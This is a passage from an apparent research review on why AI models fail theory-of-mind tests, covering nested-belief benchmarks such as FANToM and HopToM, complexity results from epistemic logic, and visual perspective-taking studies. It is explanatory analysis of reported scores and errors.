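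Similar doubts apply to the access label. Three trained people all agreed on this label for 86% of statements, compared with 99% for the label for how deeply a belief is nested, so some of the models' errors may reflect unclear cases. The drop in score from facts to beliefs is more trustworthy than either score alone, though facts are also easier to match to an answer key because the story states them outright.

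False-belief stories most require a reader to set reality aside, so if weak inhibition were the problem, they should have been among the hardest. Instead, they were among the easier stories in the first stage. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.6 on them, its best result on any of the seven kinds of story, and 55.1 on stories in which someone drops a hint.

### FANToM asks about access and belief together

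*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), the source of Jung and colleagues' conversations, allows a closer comparison because it asks both who has access to a piece of information and what they believe about it. In its opening example, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. After Kailey returns, the respondent has to choose between two statements of what she believes about the dog's breed. The respondent also has to list everyone who knows the breed, and answer yes or no to whether each person knows it. Kim and colleagues describe the listing questions as prerequisites for the belief question. A respondent who hasn't noticed that Kailey missed the remark can't soundly infer what she believes.

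If models knew who had heard what and failed only to derive beliefs from it, they should be better at listing who had the information than at choosing a belief. In 2023 they were much worse at listing, and a 2026 rerun on 174 of the question sets found that current models were also worse at it.

The rerun also shows that models have improved a lot. GPT-5.5 answered every question in a set correctly 67.4% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all exceeded 60%. GPT-4 scored 12.3% in 2023, though Kim and colleagues got 26.6% from one version of it by telling it to reason step by step. The comparison over time is approximate because the rerun used a language model as the grader instead of the original automatic rules.

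Eleven student volunteers answered 32 sets between them and got 28 (87.5%) entirely right, so the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. GPT-5.5 probably still scores below the human rate.

The format of the answers explains at least part of the reversed order. A guess on the belief question has a 50% chance of being right, whereas a list is marked correct only if it includes everyone who knows and nobody who doesn't. As with whole-story scoring, one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. This explanation is consistent with people scoring about the same on lists as on beliefs, because someone who is almost never wrong about one individual loses little accuracy by judging several.

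Kim and colleagues' yes-or-no questions remove most of this disadvantage. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 90.3 when asked about one person at a time whether they had the information. The same version of GPT-4 got 63.8% of first-order belief questions right. In that format, GPT-4 did better on access than on belief, as Jung and colleagues' view implies. The comparison is loose because the two scores use different measures and Kim and colleagues deliberately wrote wrong belief answers that echo the conversation. Still, it shows that the results for lists do not refute the view, although they do rule out using FANToM's overall scores as evidence for it.

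### What the models got wrong

The rerun showed two kinds of error. In the first, a model assumes that a latecomer knows what was said before he arrived. In one conversation, Josue tells a group how volunteering in a village in Ecuador changed his priorities, and Nathaniel joins afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as though Nathaniel had heard the story. Weak inhibition would produce this error, since the model has read Josue's remarks and fails to set them aside. Failing to notice when Nathaniel arrived would also produce it, and the answer alone does not show which occurred.

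The second error is the opposite, attributing too little knowledge. Tatianna tells a group how she has used her own hardships to help others, and Cash hears Jada praise her for it. GPT-5.5 inferred too little about what the listeners learned, as though hearing a remark were not enough without an explicit statement that someone had taken it in. When models had to list names, they persistently made this kind of mistake and left out people who did know.

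When a model leaves out someone who knows, too much inhibition would be a better explanation than too little. In 2023, models more often listed people who did not know. Step-by-step prompting reduced that error but made most models more likely to leave out people who did. Current models may have moved further in the same direction. If so, some of the remaining errors occur because models require too much evidence before saying that someone knows something, not because they cannot separate a character's knowledge from their own.

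Some of the remaining errors may not be errors. In one conversation, Elena hears Collin describe a New Year's Eve tradition in his family, then leaves. Nina arrives and says she is back, and Collin calls her Elena. The test question is what Collin believes about Nina's knowledge of the tradition. According to the answer key, he believes she does not know about it, because she was not there when he described it. The model answered that he believes she does know, because he has mistaken her for Elena. That answer is at least as good as the official one, because it takes into account Collin's point of view and not just who was present.

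The mix-up probably arose because Kim and colleagues had a language model write the conversations, with instructions that described each person who joined as someone coming back after leaving. In one sample they published, Hazel leaves to look after her pet, and then Alec, who has not spoken before, announces that he is back. Annotators checked the answers to the belief questions and removed about 9% of the question sets, but at least one flawed set remained. Because a single disputed answer fails a whole set, even a few flawed sets would noticeably lower the strictest scores.

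### Where second-order belief fits in

Jung and colleagues did not compare first-order with second-order questions, so their experiments cannot show whether the step from perception to belief gets harder with each layer. OmniToM suggests it may not. Labelling accuracy was 72.2% for first-order beliefs and 75.3% for deeper ones, and six of the nine models were also better at extracting the deeper beliefs. In FANToM, GPT-4 scored slightly higher on second-order beliefs (66.7%) than on first-order ones.

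FANToM's second-order questions can have the same weakness as the short sentences about the colour of a cup. If David heard about the dog and noticed that Kailey was absent, he thinks she does not know the breed. He is right, so a model can ignore David and still answer correctly. OmniToM's results are harder to dismiss, because a model has to produce or label the nested belief itself.

The view leaves out a step that the key story requires. A model can correctly identify that Ann and Ben both saw the move to the box. If it reasons only from the moves they both saw, it will answer that Ben thinks Ann thinks the key is in the box. To reach the correct answer, "drawer", it must also use the fact that Ben did not see Ann at the window. Weak inhibition of the truth would instead lead to the answer "shelf".

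In its precise form, the inhibition account explains reality errors well, but it explains little about the shallower-belief errors that Chen and colleagues found most often in their second-order stories. A defender could reply that Ben does not know Ann was watching, and that the model has failed to inhibit this fact. But inhibition would then cover almost any failure to use the right evidence, and the account would no longer predict which wrong answer a model gives.

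## Second explanation: each layer of belief needs its own evidence

In the story about the key, Ben's two beliefs come from two different events. He moved the key to the box himself, but the last thing he knows Ann saw was the two of them putting it in the drawer. A reader who relies on Ben's move for both beliefs will answer "box". You et al. argue that nested questions are hard because each layer of belief can rest on a different event, and a model has to find the right one. They call the number of different events the question's effective order.

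Unlike weak inhibition, this explanation predicts that models will make errors by reporting a shallower belief than the one asked for. It also predicts that a nested question will be easy when a single event provides the evidence for every layer, however many times the word "thinks" appears.

### How to count the events

The count starts with the outermost person and adds one person at a time. "Where does Ben think Ann thinks the key is?" contains two questions, which You et al. call prefixes: where Ben thinks the key is, and where Ben thinks Ann thinks it is. Each prefix has its own latest relevant event, which determines the answer. An event is relevant to the first if it changes where Ben thinks the key is, and to the second only if Ben knew about the event and believed, rightly or wrongly, that Ann did too.

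Call the latest event for the first prefix s₁, the latest event for the second s₂, and so on up to sₖ for a question with k layers. The effective order is the number of different events among them:

r = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}|

It can never exceed k, and a question has full effective order when r equals k. The key story gives these results:

| Question | Prefix | Latest event that settles it | Answer | r |
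|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Ben think Ann thinks the key is? | Ben | Ben moves the key to the box | Box | |
| | Ben, Ann | Ann and Ben put the key in the drawer | Drawer | 2 |
| Where does Ann think Ben thinks the key is? | Ann | Ben moves the key to the box | Box | |
| | Ann, Ben | Ben moves the key to the box | Box | 1 |

Carl's move isn't part of the evidence for either answer because neither Ann nor Ben knows about it. Both questions ask about one person's belief about another's belief, but only the one about what Ben thinks Ann thinks requires two events. Ann watched Ben move the key, so that one event determines both what she thinks and what she thinks he thinks. When asked what Ann thinks Ben thinks, a model could therefore ignore either person and still correctly answer "box".

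Huang, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models*, had already proposed measuring difficulty by events instead of wording. They count the changes a reader must track in whatever the question is about, such as an apple's location or Bob's belief about it. They add a discounted count of the changes to everything else, because a reader has to check whether each one matters. Effective order has no term for irrelevant events.

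### Older tests rarely need an event for each layer

You and colleagues calculated the effective order of the most deeply nested questions in three existing tests. They used the event logs that generated the stories, so mistakes in the official answers did not affect the results.

| Test | Layers | Questions | Average effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
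| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions, only three need four different events, and 89 need one or two. Across Hi-ToM, 54% of the layers that need no event of their own add a person who shares the event behind an outer layer, as Ben does in "Where does Ann think Ben thinks the key is?" In another 33%, one person sees more than another, but nothing happens to the object in between. In the remaining 13%, a single claim or explicit statement in the story settles several layers.

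In 85% of the fourth-order questions, the correct answer also matches either the answer to a shorter prefix or the object's real location. Hi-ToM's official answers are unreliable at this depth too. Each question appears in two prompt formats, and for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions, the two copies have different official answers.

MoToMQA, which uses handwritten stories, has the same weakness. You et al. used a language model to find the events behind the test's statements, and no statement above the third level had full effective order. Tests for people can have this weakness too. You et al. cite a 2023 study by Ross Wilson and others, in which people's scores dropped sharply once they could no longer answer deeply nested questions from part of the chain.

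The audit weakens much of the older evidence about nesting, including evidence that models handle it well. If the second-order questions that Jung and colleagues took from ToMi resembled the rest, a model could answer nearly two-thirds of them from a single event. Answering those correctly would not show that the model can keep two people's beliefs apart.

### Scores when every layer has its own event

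You et al. built a new test, HopToM, by deciding who would see what before writing any text. They made ten plots covering situations such as secret observation, deception, inattention and someone learning only later what another person knew. Each plot has ten versions with different names, settings and objects, and each version is written as both a narrative and a dialogue, for a total of 200 texts.

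Each text has five certified questions, one at each order from first to fifth, all with full effective order, and four controls at orders two to five. A control has nested wording, but some of its layers share an event or its answer matches that of a simpler question. There are 1,000 certified questions and 800 controls in total. Models answer in their own words.

You et al. tested four models in September 2026 with direct prompting. Each score is the percentage of certified questions a model answered correctly, out of 200 at each order.

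| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

The drop of 29 points between first and second order is good evidence that nesting itself makes the questions harder. The questions at every order are about the same texts, so longer or more complicated stories cannot explain the drop. GPT-6 Sol's scores also fall faster than they would if each layer simply added another chance of error. A model that got each layer right 92% of the time, independently of the others, would answer 85% of second-order questions and 72% of fourth-order questions correctly. GPT-6 Sol answered 62% and 32.5% correctly.

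The rest of the table fits the view less well. The average hardly changes between second and third order, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did better on third-order questions, which should have been clearly harder if difficulty rose with each additional event. The 200 questions at each order are versions of only ten, so one or two unusually easy plots could be hiding a decline.

The order of events may also help models answer the deepest questions. In HopToM, the deeper a layer of belief is, the earlier in the story the event behind it occurs, so a model that tends to name an early location will get some of these questions right. You et al. suggest that this is why GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher at fifth order than at fourth.

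Claude Opus 5.5's scores depend heavily on the answer format. On the certified questions about narratives, it scored 35.2% when it answered in its own words and 89.2% when it chose from seven options. GPT-6 Sol scored about 55% both ways. The wrong options could include what was actually true and the answer to a shorter prefix, so Claude would not reach 89% just by discarding implausible options. You and colleagues prefer the open-ended scores because options can supply clues. Even so, Claude can evidently recognise many answers that it does not produce unaided, so its low scores in the table do not show that it cannot work out nested beliefs. All four models also do much better at fourth and fifth order when they reason at length first.

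### Controls are easier, but not easy

If separate events are the obstacle, models should do better on the controls, which have equally deep wording but need fewer events. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, two smaller open models, did clearly better on them at orders two to four. For the four larger models the advantage was modest. Averaged over orders two to five, GPT-6 Sol scored about 47% on certified questions and 56% on controls. The other three scored 27% or 28% on certified questions and between 33% and 39% on controls. (The comparison is rough because the control scores cover only the narratives.)

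The larger models therefore missed more than half of the controls on average, so needing a separate event for each layer cannot be the whole difficulty. But the gap may understate how much this requirement matters, because the higher-order controls still require several events, with an average of 2.7 at fourth order and 3.1 at fifth order.

Each layer of a certified question has its own event, but the answer can still match that of a simpler question, for instance when an object returns to an earlier place. Among certified questions with at least two layers, Gemma answered 64% correctly and Qwen3 56% when the answers matched, but both answered 10% correctly when they differed. So most of their correct answers came from questions that they could have answered without following every layer.

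People found the certified questions hard too. Twenty people from a Chinese online survey panel read three of the stories and answered all nine questions about each. They scored 58.3% at first order, 31.7% at second, 58.3% at third, 6.7% at fourth and 11.7% at fifth. They could not reread a story while answering, whereas the models had the full text. They probably missed so many first-order questions because they had forgotten parts of the story, so these scores are a poor measure of how well people reason about beliefs.

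Comparing people's scores on certified questions and controls is more informative, since poor memory would affect both. At second order, people got 76.7% of the controls right and 31.7% of the certified questions. At fourth order, the figures were 41.7% and 6.7%. These gaps are much larger than those for the four models and fit the view well. But there was no clear gap at third or fifth order, and each score comes from just three questions. The controls also always came after the certified questions, when people had thought about the story for longer.

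### Models answer from the wrong event

You et al. also examined how Gemma and Qwen3 reach their answers. They prevented each model from using one paragraph of the story at a time and measured how much less likely its original answer became. They report the change in nats, a logarithmic unit. A drop of 12 nats makes an answer about 160,000 times less likely.

When the models answered correctly, they relied on the paragraph describing the event that determines the answer to the full question. Hiding that paragraph lowered support for the correct answer by an average of 16.7 nats in Gemma and 12.1 in Qwen3. Hiding a paragraph that determines the answer to one of the shorter prefixes lowered it by only 0.5 and 0.2 nats, respectively.

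Many wrong answers were correct for a shorter prefix, including 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's at fourth order. You and colleagues analysed 214 such errors by Gemma and 187 by Qwen3 across all orders. In 81% of Gemma's and 90% of Qwen3's, the paragraph with the event that answers the shorter prefix had the largest effect on the model's answer, and hiding the paragraph with the right event had almost no effect.

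Most second-order errors gave the innermost person's own belief. If the question is what Ben thinks Ann thinks, this error gives what Ann thinks, while the answer to the shorter prefix is what Ben thinks. Both answers are "box" in the key story, but they differ in other stories. The analysis of hidden paragraphs covers only errors that match a shorter prefix, so it is less informative about the most common second-order error, in which the model seems to drop the first person in the chain instead of the last.

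The same experiment casts doubt on the view if it is taken literally. Correct answers depended on about one paragraph, however many events the question involved. The models did not gather evidence for each layer, and they did not need to, because Ben's own belief about the key does not affect what he thinks Ann thinks. His move to the box matters only because a reader might mistake it for the relevant event.

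Effective order therefore counts the events that are candidate answers, not the steps a reader must carry out. You et al. acknowledge that it does not establish how much computation a question requires. This reading also makes it less surprising that scores are flat between second and third order, because once a story contains one tempting wrong event, adding another may make little difference.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. You et al. copied parts of the model's internal state between pairs of third-order questions that differed in one name. Information about each person travelled directly from their name to the end of the question, largely without passing through the other names. A model that worked out Ben's view, then Ann's within it, might be expected to pass information along a chain from one name to the next. The result does not rule out such a chain, since the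 model could represent the intermediate beliefs somewhere the experiment did not examine.

### What logic says about the cost of nesting

Logicians have studied whether nesting makes belief problems hard to compute. They often use dynamic epistemic logic, which represents what people know as a set of possible situations and records which of these each person cannot tell apart. Events update this set. Suppose Sally leaves a marble in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. The update includes two possible events, one in which Anne moves the marble without Sally's knowledge and one in which it stays where it is. Each situation combines with every event that could occur in it, so one update can double the number of situations.

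Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, analysed the general problem of deciding whether a statement about beliefs is true after a series of updates to a starting situation. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists expect that no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in a reasonable time.

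Van de Pol and colleagues then asked which features of a problem make it intractable. The problem is already intractable with one person and one layer of belief, so limiting the depth of nesting does not help. Limiting both the number of updates and the number of possible events in each one helps. With e possible events per update and u updates, the number of situations can grow by a factor of eᵘ. If each update has two possible events, ten updates give a factor of 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. They conclude that the difficulty comes from reasoning about change rather than from anything special about thinking about minds.

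This supports the idea that events matter more than wording, but it does not explain why models fail on short stories. An earlier paper, *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016), notes that formal versions of the false-belief task had used at most four possible events per update. A story in which a key moves three times is far too small for the number of situations to become unmanageable. The paper also warns that a tractable problem can still be hard for people, for example because it overloads working memory.

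Bolander and Lequen (2022), in *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates*, reconsidered whether nesting makes belief reasoning hard by distinguishing the depth of a question from the depth of the reasoning needed to answer it. Suppose Ben will move the key only if he thinks Ann thinks it is in the drawer. Then the answer to "Where is the key?" depends on a second-order belief, although the question mentions no beliefs. Bolander and Lequen proved that the required depth never exceeds o + uc, where o is the depth of the question, u is the number of updates and c is the maximum length of the conditions under which events occur.

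They also showed that the problem becomes tractable for a reasoner with a fixed depth limit, provided that the numbers of people and basic facts are also fixed. Such a reasoner will get some answers wrong, like a child who can follow first-order but not second-order beliefs. Bolander and Lequen take this as some evidence that the required depth is the source of the difficulty after all, though they call their discussion informal. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (2023) similarly describes nesting as the main contributor to the computation needed to check a statement.

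These results do not contradict each other, because they concern different depths. Limiting the depth of the question leaves the problem hard, because the events can still require deeper reasoning. Effective order can show that a question is shallower than it sounds, but it can never exceed the number of layers in the question, so it would miss the second-order belief hidden behind "Where is the key?"

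Planning to give someone a belief is harder still in general. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, proved that no algorithm can always decide whether any series of actions will reach a given belief goal. This holds even if the conditions for the actions involve at most one layer of belief and the actions change only what people know. Some planning tasks can still be easy. According to *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024), if a plan with at most u actions exists, a search that reasons to depth cu + o will find it, where c is the number of layers of belief in the conditions for actions and o is the number in the goal. When the conditions mention no beliefs, c is zero, and a second-order goal needs reasoning only to depth two, however long the plan.

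### Newer models plan for both orders equally well

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, the planning study, uses conditions of this simple kind. The respondent receives a list of goals, such as making Olivia believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. It then moves people and objects between rooms until the goals are met. Characters go wherever they are sent and believe what they have seen. Six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, attempted 600 tasks set in places such as a hospital and a hotel.

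On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 achieved every goal about 80% of the time, compared with 55% for people, who used a visual click-and-drag version. People and all the models did best on goals about plain facts, such as where an object should end up. First-order and second-order belief goals were about equally hard for people and the newer models. If every added layer created a new difficulty, the second-order goals should have been harder for both.

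The result is weaker evidence against the view than it looks, because the second-order goals in this study do not require a separate event for each layer of belief. Suppose the goal is for Ben to think that Ann thinks the key is in the drawer, while Ann thinks it is in the box and it is really on the shelf. The model can put the key in the drawer in front of both of them, send Ben away, move the key to the box in front of Ann, send her away too, and then move the key to the shelf. Ben has seen only one event, which determines both what he thinks and what he thinks Ann thinks, so the effective order is one.

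The simple goals in the study specify the nested belief, the inner person's belief, and the facts, but not the outer person's own belief. A planner can therefore keep the outer person's view as simple as possible. If the goal also required Ben himself to think the key is in the box, a second event would be needed. Some of the study's combined goals may include such requirements, and analyzing those goals separately would be a better test.

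Two other differences make the planning results hard to compare with HopToM's scores. The models could use up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning before each action, whereas the HopToM scores come from direct prompting. Success at planning also did not guarantee that a model could answer questions about the same beliefs. In 74 of the 440 false-belief tasks, GPT-5 produced all the required beliefs but made at least one mistake when asked about them in a ready-made story. In 62 others, it answered every question correctly but failed to produce the beliefs.

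## Third explanation: multimodal models fail to take another's viewpoint

A reader of the key story learns from the text that Ann watched Ben through a window, but someone looking at a picture of the scene would have to work out what she could see. A cupboard between the window and the box, for example, might have kept her from seeing the key go in. A model that misjudges this will get Ann's belief wrong even if it reasons perfectly about beliefs. On this view, models that seem bad at attributing beliefs in images and video are failing at an earlier step, which is working out what another person could see from where they stood.

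Psychologists distinguish viewpoint taking from judging whether someone can see an object, as Prunty, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026). Adults judge visibility quickly by following a line of sight. Viewpoint taking, such as realising that a 6 on the floor looks like a 9 from the other side, takes more effort because they have to set aside their own view and mentally rotate the scene. Most false-belief stories require only a judgement of visibility, since it makes no difference whether the box was on Ann's left or her right.

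### High scores on intention, low scores on viewpoint

*Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports how 37 models did on two tests. IntentBench has 100 questions about what people in a picture are trying to do, often in ambiguous everyday situations. PerspectBench has 241 questions adapted from Jean Piaget's three mountains task, in which a child sees a model landscape from one side and picks the photograph that shows how it looks from another. PerspectBench replaces the mountains with groups of three or four cans and places a doll at different angles to them.

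Every model beat chance on the intention test, and GPT-4o came close to human accuracy, but no model beat chance (about 29%) on the viewpoint test. Larger models tended to do better on intention, with size accounting for 28% of the variation in scores. On viewpoint, larger models tended to do slightly worse, but size accounted for less than 2% of the variation. A model's score on one test did not predict its score on the other.

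Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the tests differ in more than the ability they measure. Models may have seen more pictures like IntentBench's in training, and they may be unable to tell how the cans are positioned. Gao and colleagues reply that a model that couldn't tell would guess and so score near chance. The models scored clearly below chance, as they would if they kept reporting the camera's view. This is a good reply about the cans, but it doesn't address the possible difference in training data. The human scores are also less informative than they look, because Gao and colleagues rewrote any question that fewer than 80% of participants got right.

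Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025) included the study in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop collection. An overlapping team presented a larger dataset, Omni-Perspective, in *Do Vision Language Models infer human intention without visual perspective-taking?* (2025). It has questions at five levels about each real-world image, so tests of different abilities use the same pictures. Across 61 models and more than 2,200 questions, the results followed the expected human sequence of abilities except in viewpoint taking. The weakness on viewpoint therefore does not seem to come only from unfamiliar pictures.

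Members of the same team then tried to find out which part of viewpoint taking fails. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models a toy monkey behind a card with characters such as "81" on it, and asked what the monkey sees. They tested 103 publicly available models, none from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. On average, the models chose the official answer ("18" for "81") 9% of the time and repeated the camera's view 76% of the time. Guessing would score 25%.

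For 24 of the models, Wang and colleagues also tested the component abilities. The models recognised 90% of the time that the monkey's view differed from the camera's. When asked only how the characters look after a half-turn, they scored 26%, about the same as guessing. Models that scored higher on rotation also scored higher on the monkey question, but recognising that the views differed was unrelated to performance on that question. These models seem to understand that people see things differently but to lack the geometry to work out how.

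However, some of the errors may come from a confusing question. The official answers turn the characters upside down, which would be right for a card lying flat between the camera and the monkey. But Wang and colleagues describe a card standing upright with its back to the monkey, so a real onlooker in the monkey's position would see no writing at all.

### Judging what someone can see is easier

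Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Recognition*, asked simpler questions about photographs of a single Lego figure and a single object. They took 144 photographs, varying where the object stood, which way the figure faced and whether the camera was at ground level or overhead. Models answered in their own words. These are the scores of three of the nine models, in percent:

| Question | GPT-4o | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
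|---|---|---|---|
| How many figures are there? | 100 | 100 | 97.9 |
| In which compass direction from the figure is the object? | 98.6 | 95.8 | 89.9 |
| Which way is the figure facing? | 72.9 | 64.6 | 55.6 |
| Does the figure see the object? | 87.5 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| Where is the object from the figure's point of view? | 59.0 | 39.6 | 35.1 |

The models could say what was in the scene and where it stood. Their trouble began when the answer depended on which way the figure was facing. GPT-4o judged visibility fairly well, but the other two models scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing. (Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, lost marks on 39 photographs by objecting that a toy figure cannot really see.)

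Prunty and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on pictures of a person seen from above, with a letter or number on the floor. In a pilot, the models struggled to tell which way the person was looking, so the researchers added an arrow to show it. With the arrow, o4-mini correctly judged whether the person could see the symbol 98% or 99% of the time when the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer or the opposite way. At angles in between, it scored just over 80%. The other reasoning model, o3, scored between 75% and 79% at every angle.

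Viewpoint taking was much harder. Some questions showed two symbols on the floor and asked how the one on a person's left or right looked to that person. On these, o3 scored 77% if the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer and 31% if they faced roughly the opposite way. On simpler questions about how a single symbol looked, o3 and o4-mini did best when the two views were either the same or exactly opposite. That pattern suggests the models use a shortcut, such as swapping left and right, which works for someone directly opposite but not for someone standing at a right angle.

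Models also have this difficulty when a scene is described in text. Prunty and colleagues also used the Director Task, in which a director stands on the far side of a grid of objects and cannot see into some of the cells. If he asks for the smallest star, the respondent must choose the smallest one he can see. The models did better when the grid came as text instead of a picture, but they struggled under the same conditions in both formats. The low perception scores that Tong and colleagues found also came from written scenes. Models therefore seem to have a general weakness in spatial reasoning, and images add further errors.

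Results from late 2025 and 2026 suggest that the weakness remains. *LeRF* (September 2026) reports that vision-language models still often default to the camera's viewpoint, although they improve when trained to mark the other viewer's frame of reference on the image. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also struggled with Chen and colleagues' intention stories that require pictures, such as the one about the biggest cookie.

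The explanation works well for those stories, because they depend on how things look to someone. It works less well for ordinary false-belief questions, which depend on whether someone can see something. GPT-4o scored 87.5% on visibility, so mistakes about visibility would still cause some wrong answers about beliefs, but far fewer than its 59% on viewpoint would suggest.

### Where B thinks A is

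None of these tests asks about beliefs, so they cannot show that a viewpoint error leads to a wrong belief answer. Zhou and Kong (2026), in *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion*, measured both steps in one task. A wears a camera and microphones, B is another person nearby, and a model has to use A's recording to say where B thinks A is, for example "front-left". (Zhou and Kong call this second-order belief, but by the usual count it is first-order.)

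They divided the work into two stages. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro watches the video and notes where B is and which way B is facing. In the second, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads the notes and infers B's belief, beginning with whether A is within B's field of view. Call the angle between the direction B faces and the direction from B to A α, and the width of B's field of view Φ. B can see A if

|α| ≤ Φ/2

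Zhou and Kong give the example of a 120° field of view, where B can see A only if A is within 60° of straight ahead. Suppose B faces A and then turns 40° to B's own left. A is still in view, now ahead and to the right. The model works this out by reversing the direction from A to B and rotating it to match the way B is facing. If B turns 100° instead, A is out of view, and the model has to use sounds such as footsteps, together with A's movements, to estimate where B would think A is.

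The best version of this pipeline answered 50.7% of the questions correctly. Gemini scored 34.4% when it answered directly from the recording. A second direct baseline scored 24.4%, but on a different part of the dataset, so it is not a fair comparison. The questions had three or four options, so both baselines were close to guessing. Zhou and Kong's abstract gives a baseline of 42%, which matches neither figure in their results table.

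The first stage picked B's correct orientation from four options only 59.7% of the time. If every misreading led to a wrong final answer, the second stage would be right about 85% of the time when given the correct orientation. The true figure is probably lower, because a misreading can still lead to a right answer by luck. Even so, many of the pipeline's errors on belief questions must come from the first stage.

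Zhou and Kong describe sound as indispensable when A and B cannot see each other, but adding it in those cases raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, and the pipeline scored best overall without it. The pipeline's gain over the direct baseline seems to come from writing down B's position and orientation before reasoning about them.

The task also tests belief less than its wording suggests. The correct answers come from SAVVY, an existing dataset about where people and objects are, so they seem to record A's actual position relative to B. If so, B is never wrong, and a model can answer every question by working out the geometry. The study is good evidence that models misread orientation and that this makes later answers less accurate, but it cannot show whether a model with the right orientation would handle a false belief.

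### Most of the Minecraft gap does not involve another person

*SOMI-TOM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports two large gaps between people and models, but these are weaker evidence for the explanation than they first appear. In the test, three AI-controlled characters in the video game Minecraft gather materials and make things such as boats. In the first-person questions, a model answers as one character partway through a task and says which materials that character or another has. It receives screenshots, the characters' dialogue and messages from the game. In the third-person questions, the model watches a video of the whole task and identifies the characters' goal or what each of them did.

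People scored 90.0% on the first-person questions, 40.1 points above the models' average when the models were told to reason step by step and 49.4 points above it when they were not. On the third-person questions, people scored 93.3%, 26.4 points above the models' average. That average covers both kinds of prompt and a partly different set of models, so the smaller gap does not show that a first-person view is harder.

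A third of the first-person questions ask what the model's own character has, which doesn't require taking anyone else's viewpoint. With step-by-step reasoning, the models averaged 37 points below people on these questions and 41 points below on questions about other characters. Failure to take another's viewpoint therefore doesn't explain most of the gap.

Fan and colleagues describe mainly bookkeeping errors. A character makes 12 planks and uses four for a table, but the model still counts 12. Another character says it will collect three logs but finds only two, and the model counts three.

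### Recognising what is in the scene is not enough

A defender of this explanation might say that the models fail because they cannot see the relevant part of the scene. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this with real-world videos in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*. Their full set has 8,000 questions about movement, viewpoints and people's goals. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57%, while 11 trained people averaged 91%.

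For 200 of these questions, Gu and colleagues wrote a simpler one about something a viewer would need to notice in the same frames, such as whether an object was present or what action was happening. Six of the seven models answered between 70.5% and 86% of the simpler questions correctly, but they scored 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points lower on the original questions. The seventh model, which was the smallest, did about equally badly on both.

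This rules out a simple failure to see as the main problem for the six stronger models. They may still fail to take another's viewpoint, because a model can recognise a golf ball without knowing which side of a player it landed on. Gu and colleagues had raters classify 300 errors from three models. About 24% involved a mistaken viewpoint or frame of reference, 29% were failures to keep track of events across space and time, and 12% were recognition errors. Viewpoint errors are therefore common, but most errors have another cause.

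Gu and colleagues also compared different kinds of questions about the same 50 videos, including questions about the camera's view and about a person's goal. The three models' scores differed by only 4 to 8 points between the two kinds in each comparison, too little to distinguish from chance with so few videos. This doesn't support the idea that goals are always easier for models than spatial relations, but the sample is too small to be strong evidence against it. None of the questions was about a belief.

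### The same story with and without video

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GridToM, a test that allows a direct comparison of video and text. It has 1,296 short animations, each with a written description. Two characters move among three rooms on a grid seen from above, and neither can perceive what happens beyond a closed door. Each story comes in two versions. In one, the main character knows about a change because the door is open, and in the other the character has a false belief because the door is closed. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both versions correctly, which it would do 25% of the time by guessing.

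| Respondent | Belief question | Video only | Video and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | First-order | 5.6 | 6.2 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | Second-order | 3.4 | 5.3 | 39.9 |
| Doubao-1.5 Pro | First-order | 7.2 | 16.8 | 100 |
| Doubao-1.5 Pro | Second-order | 1.1 | 17.1 | 50.9 |
| People | First-order | 84.6 | 99.8 | 96.6 |
| People | Second-order | 81.0 | 99.8 | 96.3 |

Doubao's first-order scores are what the explanation predicts. It was perfect when the events came in writing and nearly always failed when it had to get them from the animation. (The comparison is not exact, because Doubao has separate versions for text and for images.)

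GPT-4o's results fit this explanation less well. With video and text together, it answered every first-order false-belief question correctly but only 6% of the true-belief ones. It kept answering as though the character had missed the change, whether or not the door was open. It showed the same bias with text alone, so the cause is probably not just a failure to make out the door in the animation.

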